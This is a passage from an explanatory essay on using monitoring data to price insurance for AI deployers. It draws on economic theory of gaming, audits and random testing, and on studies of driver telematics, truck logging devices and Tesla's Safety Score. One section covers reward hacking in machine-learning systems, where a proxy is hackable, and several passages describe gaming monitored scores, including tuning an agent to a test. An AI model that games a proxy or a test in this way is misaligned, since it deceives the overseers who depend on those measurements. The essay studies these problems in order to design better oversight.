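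Under their formula, the average squared error is 1 if the insurer ignores the data and gives everyone the average estimate. It is also 1 with the naive weight of 1, even after a correction for the average amount of gaming. The error falls to about 0.32 with a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 with a weight of 0.59. Almost all the improvement comes from accounting for the fact that people respond to the weight. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error by about 9%, but the insurer may find it hard to commit to the lower weight. Once deployers have responded to 0.59, their data are good enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the insurer has a reason to raise it.

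Competition adds to the temptation to use the data fully. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit data on its own would be at a disadvantage, and the same should be true of an insurer. They suggest that government intervention, or even collusion, could help.

This result depends on gaming ability being irrelevant to the insurer's decision. The conclusion can reverse if the skill that lets a deployer improve its score also helps it prevent accidents, and the insurer cares enough about that skill.

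Ian Ball extended this kind of model to several signals, each with its own scope for gaming, and asked how to combine them into one score. Frankel and Kartik report that, under certain conditions, a designer who can commit to a rule should again respond less to every signal than one who keeps re-estimating. Ball's scorer can also be an intermediary that chooses the weights but does not control how others use the score. A company that rates AI deployers for several insurers would be in that position.

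### Pass marks and scoring rules

Many decisions about AI systems will be yes or no, such as whether to insure them. In computer science, strategic classification is the study of such decisions when the people concerned can alter their data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, the Contestant spends resources to change its data, and the Jury wants to classify the Contestant by its original data.

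In the simplest case, an insurer can correct for faking by raising the pass mark. Suppose a pass is worth $100,000 to a deployer and each faked point costs $10,000. No deployer will fake more than ten points, so an insurer that wants to accept deployers with a true score of at least 70 can set the mark at 80. Only those deployers will find it worthwhile to reach the mark.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, find a similar solution when falsification is expensive enough. They call the cheating by good candidates "productive falsification" because the test works only if candidates who deserve to pass exaggerate their results. For example, a deployer who deserves to pass with a true score of 72 has to fake eight points to reach the pass mark of 80.

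As falsification gets easier, the required mark eventually exceeds the top of the scale. The best test then passes some bad candidates at random, because a candidate that already has a 30% chance of passing gains less by cheating than one with no chance. When falsification is very easy, the test must also fail some good candidates. If falsification takes no effort, the results carry no useful information unless the tester can detect it, which lets them discount a result in proportion to how much the candidate has falsified.

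This theory assumes that falsification costs money but hurts nobody. That is reasonable when a deployer practises on the test questions, but it is a bad assumption when a deployer gets a better result by weakening a filter. In that case, an insurer that raised the pass mark would encourage good deployers to become less safe.

The Jury's best rule also becomes hard to compute when there are many signals. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come close to the best rule for certain kinds of manipulation cost. For arbitrary costs, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, one that small changes can't improve, unless the computational problem classes P and PLS are equal. This is probably a minor obstacle for the handful of signals that insurers have proposed.

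In Hardt's model, the Contestant can only game. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow effort to be useful in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), and ask which rules encourage useful effort. Each action in their model can affect several measured features, and costs are proportional to effort.

Suppose an insurer scores a deployer on a standard test and on a sample of real conversations. For $1,000, real safety work adds one point to each score, while tuning the agent to the test adds three points to the test score and none to the sample score. If the insurer weights both scores equally, tuning earns three points and real work earns two. If the sample counts three times as much as the test, real work earns four and tuning still earns three. The new weights change what the deployer does, even though gaming costs the same as before. But if some trick adds two points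 to both scores for $1,000, it beats real work under any positive weights, and the insurer needs a different signal.

This works only if deployers also understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to agents who may not fully know the rule or how their actions affect the features.

### Audits and penalties

Penalties make gaming less profitable. In the discount model, suppose the insurer detects each gamed point with probability p and charges a penalty of F for each one it finds. A gamed point then earns w − pF on average, so gaming falls to (w − pF)/k and stops once pF is at least w. With a discount of $10,000 a point and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least $100,000 a point to stop gaming entirely.

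A flat penalty, such as cancelling the policy, must instead outweigh the whole profit from gaming, w²/(2k), so doubling the discount quadruples the penalty required. With the same discount, the same chance of detection and a k of 0.25, losing the policy would have to cost the deployer $2 million.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to strategic classification. In its main example, a loan applicant needs one more point. Earning a credential costs 0.6, faking income costs 0.3 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2. The loan is worth 1, and an applicant caught faking loses it and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking the assets is 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3, so the applicant fakes them. The expected cost rises to 1.0 if the lender detects 40%, and the applicant earns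 the credential instead.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that a lender should do only as much auditing as it takes to stop gaming, since every extra audit risks accusing an honest applicant. By their formula, 20% would have been enough, because faking the assets then costs as much as the credential. When applicants differ in how much they lose by being caught, the best policy allows some gaming. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare detection and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer more detection and milder penalties. An insurer would probably have the same preferences as the firm.

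Without audits, the usual advice is to give less weight to a signal that is easy to fake, or to drop it. If audits remove the incentive to fake it, the score can include it again, which helps honest applicants who do well on it.

### Secrecy and random checks

Some people would rather deployers couldn't predict how their monitoring data would be assessed. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who didn't want civil service candidates to know which parts of the syllabus they would be tested on. Bevan and Hood similarly argued in 2004 for more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals.

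*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when it helps to keep employees uncertain about how their pay will be calculated. In its model, each employee has two tasks. Some employees find the first easier and others the second, but the employer can't tell which. She wants a balance of both tasks. With simple published reward rates, she can't get both types of employee to work on both tasks, even if she lets them choose between several contracts. She instead writes two pay formulas, one favouring each task, and commits to choosing between them at random after the work is done. An employee who dislikes risk then divides his effort more evenly, so that his pay depends less on which formula is chosen.

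The employee dislikes uncertainty, so the employer has to pay him more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than random weights if the employee has no private information, if he doesn't dislike risk enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between tasks. Random weights do best when the employee strongly dislikes risk and only slightly prefers one task.

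The condition about risk is a problem for AI insurance. Suppose a random draw decides whether reducing leaks earns $3,000 a point and reducing refund errors earns $1,000, or the reverse. A large company with many other costs will care mainly about the average, which is $2,000 for each, and will work on whichever is cheaper to reduce. A start-up for which the premium is a large expense might respond as the theory predicts.

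Random testing can work even if the people being tested don't dislike risk, provided the penalties are large enough. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) compares exams to speed traps. When police are plentiful or fines are high, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Otherwise it can be better to announce the locations. Similarly, Lazear concludes that teachers should announce what an exam will cover when pupils find learning hard and monitoring is inefficient.

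Suppose an insurer can test ten of the 100 topics that a retailer's AI agent handles, and making a topic safe costs the retailer $1,000. If the penalty for failing a test is $5,000 and the topics are secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so the expected penalty is $500 and the retailer fixes none of them. If the insurer announces the ten topics, the retailer fixes those ten. With a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty on a secret topic is $2,000, so the retailer fixes all 100, but it would still fix only ten if they were announced. The insurer therefore gets more topics fixed by keeping the test secret when penalties are high and by announcing it when they are low, although the score on an announced test is weak evidence about the other 90 topics.

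An insurer can also concentrate its audits on a randomly chosen group of deployers. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, random periods of intense policing can be the best way to reduce crime. Suppose deployers stop gaming when their chance of an audit reaches 30%, but the insurer can afford to audit only 10% of them. Spreading the audits evenly would deter nobody, but the insurer could deter a third of the deployers by picking that third at random and telling them that their chance of an audit this quarter is 30%.

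### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A signal that nobody could game would be better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when that is possible for a machine-learning system. Training pushes the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards a higher reward, but developers may have to use a proxy in place of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the proxy and the true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

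Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, it earns 1.9 points on average but scores 0.9 on the proxy. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point and scores 1 on the proxy, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

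More generally, the main theorem shows that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score, which makes them useless. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have truly different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other, and a system with enough freedom can make that change. Restricting the system to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because small changes remain possible. If the system must choose from a finite list of policies, some other unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be useful.

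The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and the system's action in it. Skalse and colleagues also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. They stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

In the discount model, the signal is a + g and true safety is a − dg. This pair is hackable for every k, since a deployer could always swap real work for gaming. But if k is greater than d, the discount makes the system safer, because a deployer that counts its costs doesn't game enough to cancel out the real work. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who promises an ungameable score, but not to reject all scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a less strict definition, in which hacking occurs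 when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a baseline policy. If the baseline is what the deployer did before the discount, hacking occurs exactly when d exceeds k.

### The numbers that theory cannot supply

None of this work gives the values of k and d for AI telemetry. They will differ between signals and between ways of gaming the same signal, and they may change quickly. An AI coding agent that makes it easy to reroute conversations reduces the effort needed for gaming, but it may also reduce the effort needed to fix the retailer's agent, and k depends on which falls faster.

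An insurer may not need to know k and d separately. In the discount model, the gain in true safety divided by the gain in the score is (k − d)/(k + 1), and the best discount is this fraction of B, the value of a point of safety. If scores rise by ten points in a trial, and the insurer's own staff, posing as customers, find that safety has improved by only three, the best discount is 30% of B. If safety has got worse, the insurer should offer no discount.

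A trial like this could still give misleading results. It may be too small to make gaming worth the initial investment, or too short for deployers to learn how to game the data. It also needs an outside measurement of safety. Car insurers have one in claims, which they can compare with driving data to estimate the fraction.

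## Field studies of monitored drivers

Jin and Vasserman could compare driving data with claims because they had both for the same people, from an American insurer that offered monitoring to new customers. Their data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states and are the best evidence that rewarding good telematics (the data that cars and phones send about driving) makes driving safer as well as improving the scores.

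### Claims fell during monitoring

The volunteers were safer drivers to begin with, so comparing them with other customers would overstate the effect of monitoring. Comparing the volunteers' own claims during and after monitoring avoids that problem, but claims can change over time for other reasons, such as drivers' growing experience. Jin and Vasserman therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much the volunteers' claims changed when monitoring ended and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods.

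The table shows their simplest estimate, before adjustments, in liability claims per 1,000 drivers.

| Drivers | First six months | Later six-month periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first six months | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Not monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |

Ending monitoring seems to have raised claims by about eight per 1,000 drivers. Adjusted for age, car, location and other details, the increase is nine, which means claims were 23% lower during monitoring than after it. The average volunteer had the device in the car for only 142 days of the six months. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would reduce claims by about 30%.

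The design assumes that the two groups' claims would have moved in parallel without monitoring. Jin and Vasserman couldn't see how claims had changed before drivers joined the insurer, so they compared later periods, when nobody had a device, and found no difference in trend. Volunteers might still be unusually careful in their first months with a new insurer, but monitoring is a simpler explanation.

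The result is convincing mainly because claims measure outcomes. A driver can lower a count of hard brakes by pressing the pedal more gently, but another motorist whose car is damaged can still file a claim.

Claims rose again once the device was out of the car, and Jin and Vasserman found no sign that monitoring had taught people to drive better. This is a kind of test detection, since the drivers behaved better while the insurer was measuring them. But the monitoring lasted for months on real roads, so their better driving during that time prevented real crashes.

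The insurer used the score to set premiums for later periods, when the volunteers filed about 30% more claims than they had during monitoring. An insurer that took monitored driving as typical would have charged too little. This insurer instead based its discounts on the claims that drivers with each score filed after monitoring ended. For that purpose, the scores only had to rank drivers roughly correctly, and they did. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined monitoring, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

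Drivers knew that the insurer tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. They could look up their trips online, and the device could beep when it recorded a fault. But the insurer didn't tell them exactly how it turned the data into a discount, so they couldn't work out whether braking softly or staying at home at night would save them more money. It is unclear how much this secrecy mattered, because no group of drivers saw the full rule.

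The rewards were also modest, with an average discount for drivers who completed monitoring of about 7%, or roughly $44 on the average six-month premium. Few people would go to much trouble to cheat for that, but a company with a six-figure premium might. Jin and Vasserman think their estimate is probably higher than the effect on an average driver would be, because the programme was voluntary and people who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive.

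### Drivers who quit after seeing their projected discount

Twenty-seven percent of the drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Of those, 97% left during a two-month period when the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them leave without a penalty. Anyone who left later received the maximum surcharge.

This may be selective recording. Drivers who saw a bad projection could leave the programme before their score affected their premium, so the final scores came disproportionately from drivers who were happy with their projections. A regulator that judged the programme by its average final score would overestimate how well the participants drove.

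The insurer probably lost little. It charged drivers who quit monitoring as if it had never monitored them, and their claims were only 4% lower than those of customers who had refused monitoring from the start. Quitting let a bad driver avoid a surcharge but didn't earn a discount. Some drivers may also have quit because the discount was too small to interest them.

Early leavers could also have distorted the main result if they were the people who found they couldn't drive more safely. When Jin and Vasserman repeated the analysis with everyone who had started, and allowed for time monitored, the estimated effect was larger. Crashes don't seem to have prompted people to leave either. Of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers, only 13 came within a week of the driver leaving.

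An AI insurer that let deployers preview their scores would give them the same option to withdraw. The insurer could copy the surcharge for late withdrawal, or charge more to everyone who refuses monitoring. Jin and Vasserman's insurer avoided charging more for refusal, mainly because some state regulators disliked any price increase.

### Randomised trials with phone apps

Random assignment keeps differences between volunteers and other drivers from biasing the comparison. For *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) recruited American drivers through Facebook and Instagram and recorded their driving with a phone app that uses the same algorithms as many insurers. After six weeks of recording, the researchers randomly assigned 1,449 drivers to four groups for 12 weeks.

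The control group received no feedback. Everyone else received weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 for driving safely overall. One group received feedback on all four behaviours that the app scored, as in ordinary usage-based insurance. The researchers assigned drivers in the second group a low-scoring behaviour to work on, while drivers in the third chose their own. The app then recorded everyone for six more weeks without feedback or rewards.

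The table compares the control group with the group that received ordinary insurance feedback, after adjustment for earlier driving and personal characteristics.

| Behaviour during the 12 weeks | Control group | Ordinary insurance feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 |

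All the groups with rewards did about equally well. Compared with the control group, they sped 11–13% less, braked hard 16–21% less and accelerated rapidly 16–25% less, but their phone use did not change.

Ebert and colleagues suggest that their phone scores were too generous. A driver could score about 90 out of 100 with nearly three minutes of phone use an hour, but a speed score of 90 allowed less than 15 seconds of speeding. Before the rewards began, the average phone score was 93, the highest of the four scores, even though drivers held their phones for 6.3% of their driving time and sped for only 4%. Only about a quarter of the drivers with rewards said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week.

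Drivers sensibly worked on the behaviours with low scores, which wasn't gaming. But the scoring steered them away from fixing a habit that can multiply the odds of a crash by between two and 12. An insurer that averages several AI signals into one score could make the same mistake if it doesn't check how hard each part is to improve.

A bigger limitation is that the trial measured its main outcomes with the same app data that determined the reward. A drop in hard braking needn't mean fewer crashes. The researchers also asked drivers whether they had crashed during the previous 18 weeks. 18 drivers in the control group and 54 in the other groups combined said yes, which was 5.2% in each case. With so few reported crashes, the trial could have missed even a fairly large difference in risk.

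Some results count against gaming. Phone use did not get significantly worse while the other behaviours improved, so there was no clear displacement. The overall improvement also lasted through the final six weeks, when drivers could no longer earn money, but the app was still recording and they knew it. The trial therefore couldn't test whether they would get worse once monitoring ended, as Jin and Vasserman's drivers did after the device came out of the car.

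Ebert and colleagues also cite a study of insurance customers who reduced their hard braking but not their mileage. If Jin and Vasserman's drivers were similar, they probably had fewer claims because they drove more carefully, not because they drove less.

Drivers who could earn rewards received on average only $2.67 more than the control group's scores would have earned, so they had almost no financial reason to game the score. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what people would do for a large discount.

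An earlier randomised trial, *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, shows that phone use can fall when the reward depends on it. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) worked with 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive for seven weeks in 2019. The insurer's app measured handheld phone use but didn't count it towards their premiums. Drivers who received both money and weekly comparisons with similar drivers used their phones 15–21% less than a control group. Neither the comparisons alone nor a single payment of up to $50 at the end, on its own, had a significant effect.

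Doubling the maximum payment to $100 didn't help further. Drivers earned rewards by beating the average driver, and the best 10% earned more. The quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve, and Delgado and colleagues suggest that the average may have been too hard for them to reach. A pass mark for AI deployers could have the same weakness, since the worst deployers may see no point in trying.

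The other behaviours the app recorded stayed about the same. Drivers did not brake or accelerate hard more often, so those measures showed no sign of displacement, but drivers didn't become more careful in general either. After the rewards stopped, phone use was no longer significantly lower than in the control group. The researchers had no claims data, so it is unknown whether the drivers crashed less.

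A smaller trial, *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021), had weaker results. Ebert and colleagues reported that drivers improved on a combined safety score, but speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration did not individually change significantly.

### False passengers and duplicate accounts

The phone app in Delgado and colleagues' trial estimated whether the customer was driving on each trip, and customers had five days to correct the classification. Someone who had texted at the wheel could therefore relabel the trip as one they took as a passenger, which would remove it from their phone-use figures.

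The researchers expected this and planned a check before they began. They repeated the analysis with every trip that the app had originally classified as driving, whatever the customer said later. The same groups still showed significant reductions, so false corrections can't explain the result. Some drivers may still have made false corrections, and the check would not detect trips taken with the phone switched off or left at home.

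Banning corrections would be unfair to honest customers whose trips the app misclassifies. *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* reports that a similar app, used in Ebert and colleagues' trial, was 97% accurate at telling driver trips from others in a validation study. At that rate, it would misclassify about three trips in every hundred.

Evidence that insured drivers tamper with phone telematics seems mostly anecdotal. None of these studies measures how many customers falsely claim to be passengers or disable the app to get a discount. Such tampering could be common, since it takes a few seconds and an insurer that trusts customers' corrections would have no record of which ones were false.

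Ebert and colleagues did document cheating, but over payments for taking part. In the clearest case, some people created several accounts when the researchers were paying $15 for installing and registering the app, with no driving required. The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing internet, email and postal addresses, and began to require at least four driving trips in the first week. They had also been paying $5 a week to anyone whose app was working properly on at least four days, and began to require a driving trip for this payment too, to discourage non-drivers.

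### Truckers who obeyed the hours limit and drove faster

Since 18 December 2017, the United States has required nearly all truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device, or ELD. They may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Drivers could falsify paper logs fairly easily, and the government hoped that stricter monitoring would reduce crashes caused by tiredness. In 2015 it estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

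Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of a federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers compared a control group of eight of them with smaller carriers that the rule had forced to install the devices.

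The researchers' figures below come from *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MHL News. The unsafe driving and crash figures compare roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018.

| Measure | Independent owner-operators | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Down from 10.6% to 6.0% | Practically unchanged |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | Up 43% (from 248 to 356) | Up 6.5% |
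| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Down slightly |

Across the industry, the most serious hours violations fell by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018, so the devices improved compliance with the rules they monitored. But small carriers' drivers committed more offences that the devices didn't monitor, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. In the published University of Arkansas study, unsafe-driving violations rose by an estimated 26% for single-truck carriers, a smaller rise than in the table's simple comparison but still a large one.

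The likely reason is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. FreightWaves quotes a saying among truckers, "If the wheels aren't turnin', you're not earnin'." A driver who used to cover 660 miles in a 12-hour day, averaging 55 miles per hour, would have to average 60 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours. Balthrop told Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that a driver whose device shows 20 minutes left has an incentive "to rush a little bit more".

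This is displacement, and it may have done more harm than the hours violations it replaced. The University of Arkansas notes that research has found a fairly limited link between tiredness and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes.

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on violations. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that an early version of the study found no measurable effect on the number of crashes. Trucks averaged 1,717 crashes a week before the rule and 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report*. Small carriers' crashes rose relative to large carriers', but crashes also depend on roads, traffic and other motorists. After allowing for freight volumes and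 the numbers of carriers and inspections, the researchers concluded that small carriers' crashes had not fallen and might have risen.

The devices did not end hours violations either. Among owner-operators, the rate of violations, including false logs, levelled off at around 5–6% of inspections. The researchers think inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still find it worthwhile to break the rules. Trucks with pre-2000 engines are exempt, so a carrier could also avoid monitoring by running old ones. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, affirmed the exemption in *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), though nobody seems to have shown that carriers use it this way on a large scale.

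### The trucking industry's reply

Heller and Sanner, writing for the Truckload Carriers Association in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, argued that people were judging the devices by the wrong standard. They said the rule's only goal was compliance with the hours limits, and that regulators had expected safety to follow as a by-product. On this view, the devices worked and the hours rules needed to change. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but the government had published an estimate of the crashes the rule would prevent, so it clearly treated compliance as a sign of safety.

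Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he said that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically in the eight months after strict enforcement began, compared with the eight months before. He credited the broader telematics systems that many carriers bought with their logging devices. These systems let managers see how fast a truck is going.

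The two findings may be compatible, because Bryan looked at the whole industry, while the increase that Scott and colleagues found was mainly among small carriers. Bryan also compared August to March with April to November, so seasonal differences could have affected his result, whereas Scott and colleagues compared the same months in different years. His explanation is still plausible, because drivers would have had a harder time making up for lost hours by speeding if managers could see speed as well as hours.

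Later data have not settled the argument. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, the Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not separate the devices' effect on safety from the effects of the pandemic, new hours rules and a new drug-testing database. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved*. Too much else changed over these years to infer much about the devices from either trend.

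The OOIDA Foundation, a research group for owner-operators, accepted that the devices had not improved safety. In Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*, it warned that safety campaigners might use the study to argue for speed limiters on trucks. Regulators have since withdrawn a proposal for such limiters, and FMCSA has started two pilot programmes to find out whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. More flexible hours would reduce the pressure to rush without adding another sensor.

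### Removing crashes from the record

Outcome measures can also become less reliable when the monitored party helps decide which outcomes count. Lockridge describes another study by Scott and Balthrop, of a federal programme that lets trucking companies ask regulators to omit unpreventable crashes from the companies' safety scores. This seems like an improvement, since a crash that was someone else's fault should be a poor predictor of a company's future safety.

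Large carriers used the programme far more than small ones. Carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of their 8,291 crashes, or 9.2%, while carriers with one truck disputed 23 of 15,935, or 0.1%. Large carriers also won more often. Compared with independent drivers, they looked 25% safer on the corrected record than on the full one, but the corrected record did not predict future crashes any better.

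Every one of those disputes may have been honest, but the record still became misleading because large companies have staff to contest crashes, while owner-operators are busy driving. Frankel and Kartik model this problem, in which people differ in how easily they can improve their data. It amounts to reclassification even if nobody lies. If insurers let customers contest which incidents count, a large AI deployer with a legal team would have the same advantage over a start-up.

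### Why the results differ

The table compares what each group of researchers studied.

| Study | What affected the reward or penalty | What it left out | Evidence on crashes or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Vasserman | Mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, under a partly hidden rule | Other habits, such as phone use | Claims 23% lower during monitoring |
| Ebert and colleagues | Speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use | Mileage and time of day | Too few self-reported crashes to tell |
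| Delgado and colleagues | Phone use | All other driving behaviour | None |
| Scott and colleagues | Hours of work | Speed, following distance and lane changes | No fall, and perhaps a rise at small carriers |

The number of behaviours covered is part of the explanation. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied counted both distance and speed, so a driver who finished a trip sooner by speeding would have worsened his score. The trucking rule covered only hours. But the number of behaviours can't fully explain the results, because Delgado and colleagues rewarded a single behaviour without making hard braking or acceleration worse.

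The pressure to make up for lost output is probably more important. Someone who stops texting at the wheel has no reason to brake harder, but a trucker who stops driving illegal hours loses income unless he drives faster. The truckers also had no choice about being monitored, whereas Jin and Vasserman's drivers had volunteered. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain.

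An AI deployer is probably more like the truckers. If its insurer penalises long autonomous tasks, for example, it still has the same work to finish and may split each task into short ones that nobody reviews. Before pricing one kind of risk, an insurer should ask how its customers would make up for the lost work, and measure that too.

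## Insurance scores for cars that partly drive themselves

Tesla sells car insurance priced partly on data from an AI driver. This insurance is the closest working example of what AI insurers propose. The AI driver, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions while the human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla also makes the car, writes the software and collects the data.

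### How Tesla calculates the score

Each car has a Safety Score from 0 to 100. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives the formula for the latest version, 3.0. The formula predicts how many collisions the driver would have in a million miles of manual driving. The prediction starts at 0.328 and rises with each of seven safety factors. The definitions in the table come from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, which covers version 2.2. Tesla lists no major change to them since then, except in the weights for late-night hours.

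| Safety factor | What the car measures | Increase in predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Share of braking time above 0.3g | 25.9% per percentage point |
| Speeding | Share of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than the car ahead | 4.0% per point |
| Late-night driving | Share of driving time from 11 pm to 4 am, weighted by hour | 3.0% per point |
| Unbuckled driving | Share of time above 10 mph without a seat belt | 1.1% per point |
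| Aggressive turning | Share of turning time above 0.4g | 0.8% per point |
| Unsafe following | Share of time near the car ahead spent less than one second behind it | 0.2% per point |
| Forced disengagement | Whether the software shut itself off after three warnings to an inattentive driver | 18.1% if it happened |

Tesla then converts the prediction to a score:

Score = 118.83 − (57.44 × predicted collisions)

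With every factor at zero, the prediction is 0.328 and the score is 100. If hard braking is 2% and the other factors are zero, the prediction is 0.328 × 1.259 × 1.259 = 0.520, and the score is about 89. The first percentage point of hard braking lowers the score by five points and the second by six, because the increases in the prediction compound.

Hard braking is measured as a share of all braking time, so a driver can lower that share without braking hard any less often. Two seconds of hard braking in 100 seconds of braking is 2%. If the driver adds another 100 seconds of gentle braking on quiet streets, the figure falls to 1% and the score rises from 89 to 95.

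### What drivers said they did in 2021

When Tesla launched the score in September 2021, the main reward was early access to a test version of the self-driving software, for which some customers had already paid up to $10,000. According to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*, Elon Musk said that drivers with a score of 100 would probably get it first, then those with 99, then 98, so even drivers with high scores had a strong reason to raise them.

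Within days, one owner tweeted that he had reached 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs, not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light, and "going around the block a few times before going home". Another said he was now "blazing through yellow". Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* reproduced the tweets and noted that the owners might have been joking, but that all of this would raise a score. The extra laps would raise it by diluting the hard braking, as in the example above.

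Two informal tests supported the complaint about the formula. According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving*, Consumer Reports' testers kept exceeding the hard-braking limit in their own Tesla. When they tried to avoid this, they coasted through an intersection or failed to stop completely for a pedestrian. Loveday (2021), in *Tesla Safety Score*, described a video in which an owner lost no points for speeding, ignoring red lights or failing to signal, but lost points for braking, turning and following too closely. These tests show that the formula rewarded some dangerous driving, but they don't show how many people drove that way.

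Some owners thought the score had made driving safer. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly*, a Tesla enthusiast said he was leaving more room, scanning the road better and preparing earlier to stop. He thought most other owners were doing the same and that critics had taken jokes literally, though he mentioned a colleague who had heard of someone running a stop sign to avoid braking. He was generalising from his own driving, but the critics were also generalising, from a few tweets.

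Tesla had better data than either side. In October 2021 it said that customers who used the score were 30% less likely to crash than those who didn't (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*). According to the earnings call transcript in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2021 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, almost 150,000 cars had driven over 100 million miles with the score. An early version of Tesla's formula predicts about 68 collisions over that distance even for faultless drivers, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Selection might explain much of it, because these owners had volunteered for scoring, and Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring.

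Tesla's finance chief also said on the call that the safest tier of drivers had several times fewer collisions than lower tiers. If so, the score still predicted crashes after it had become a target. The evidence suggests that some owners may have gamed the score while the average owner drove more carefully, but Tesla didn't publish enough data to confirm either.

### How Tesla changed the formula

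Tesla has since fixed some of the faults that critics found. By version 2.1, the score no longer counted hard braking when the car detected a yellow light, and Tesla had added speeding, late-night driving and unbuckled driving. Version 2.2 widened the definition of speeding and stopped counting collision warnings. Consumer Reports had wanted Tesla to reward braking for cyclists and pedestrians, but version 2.2 still penalised hard braking for them.

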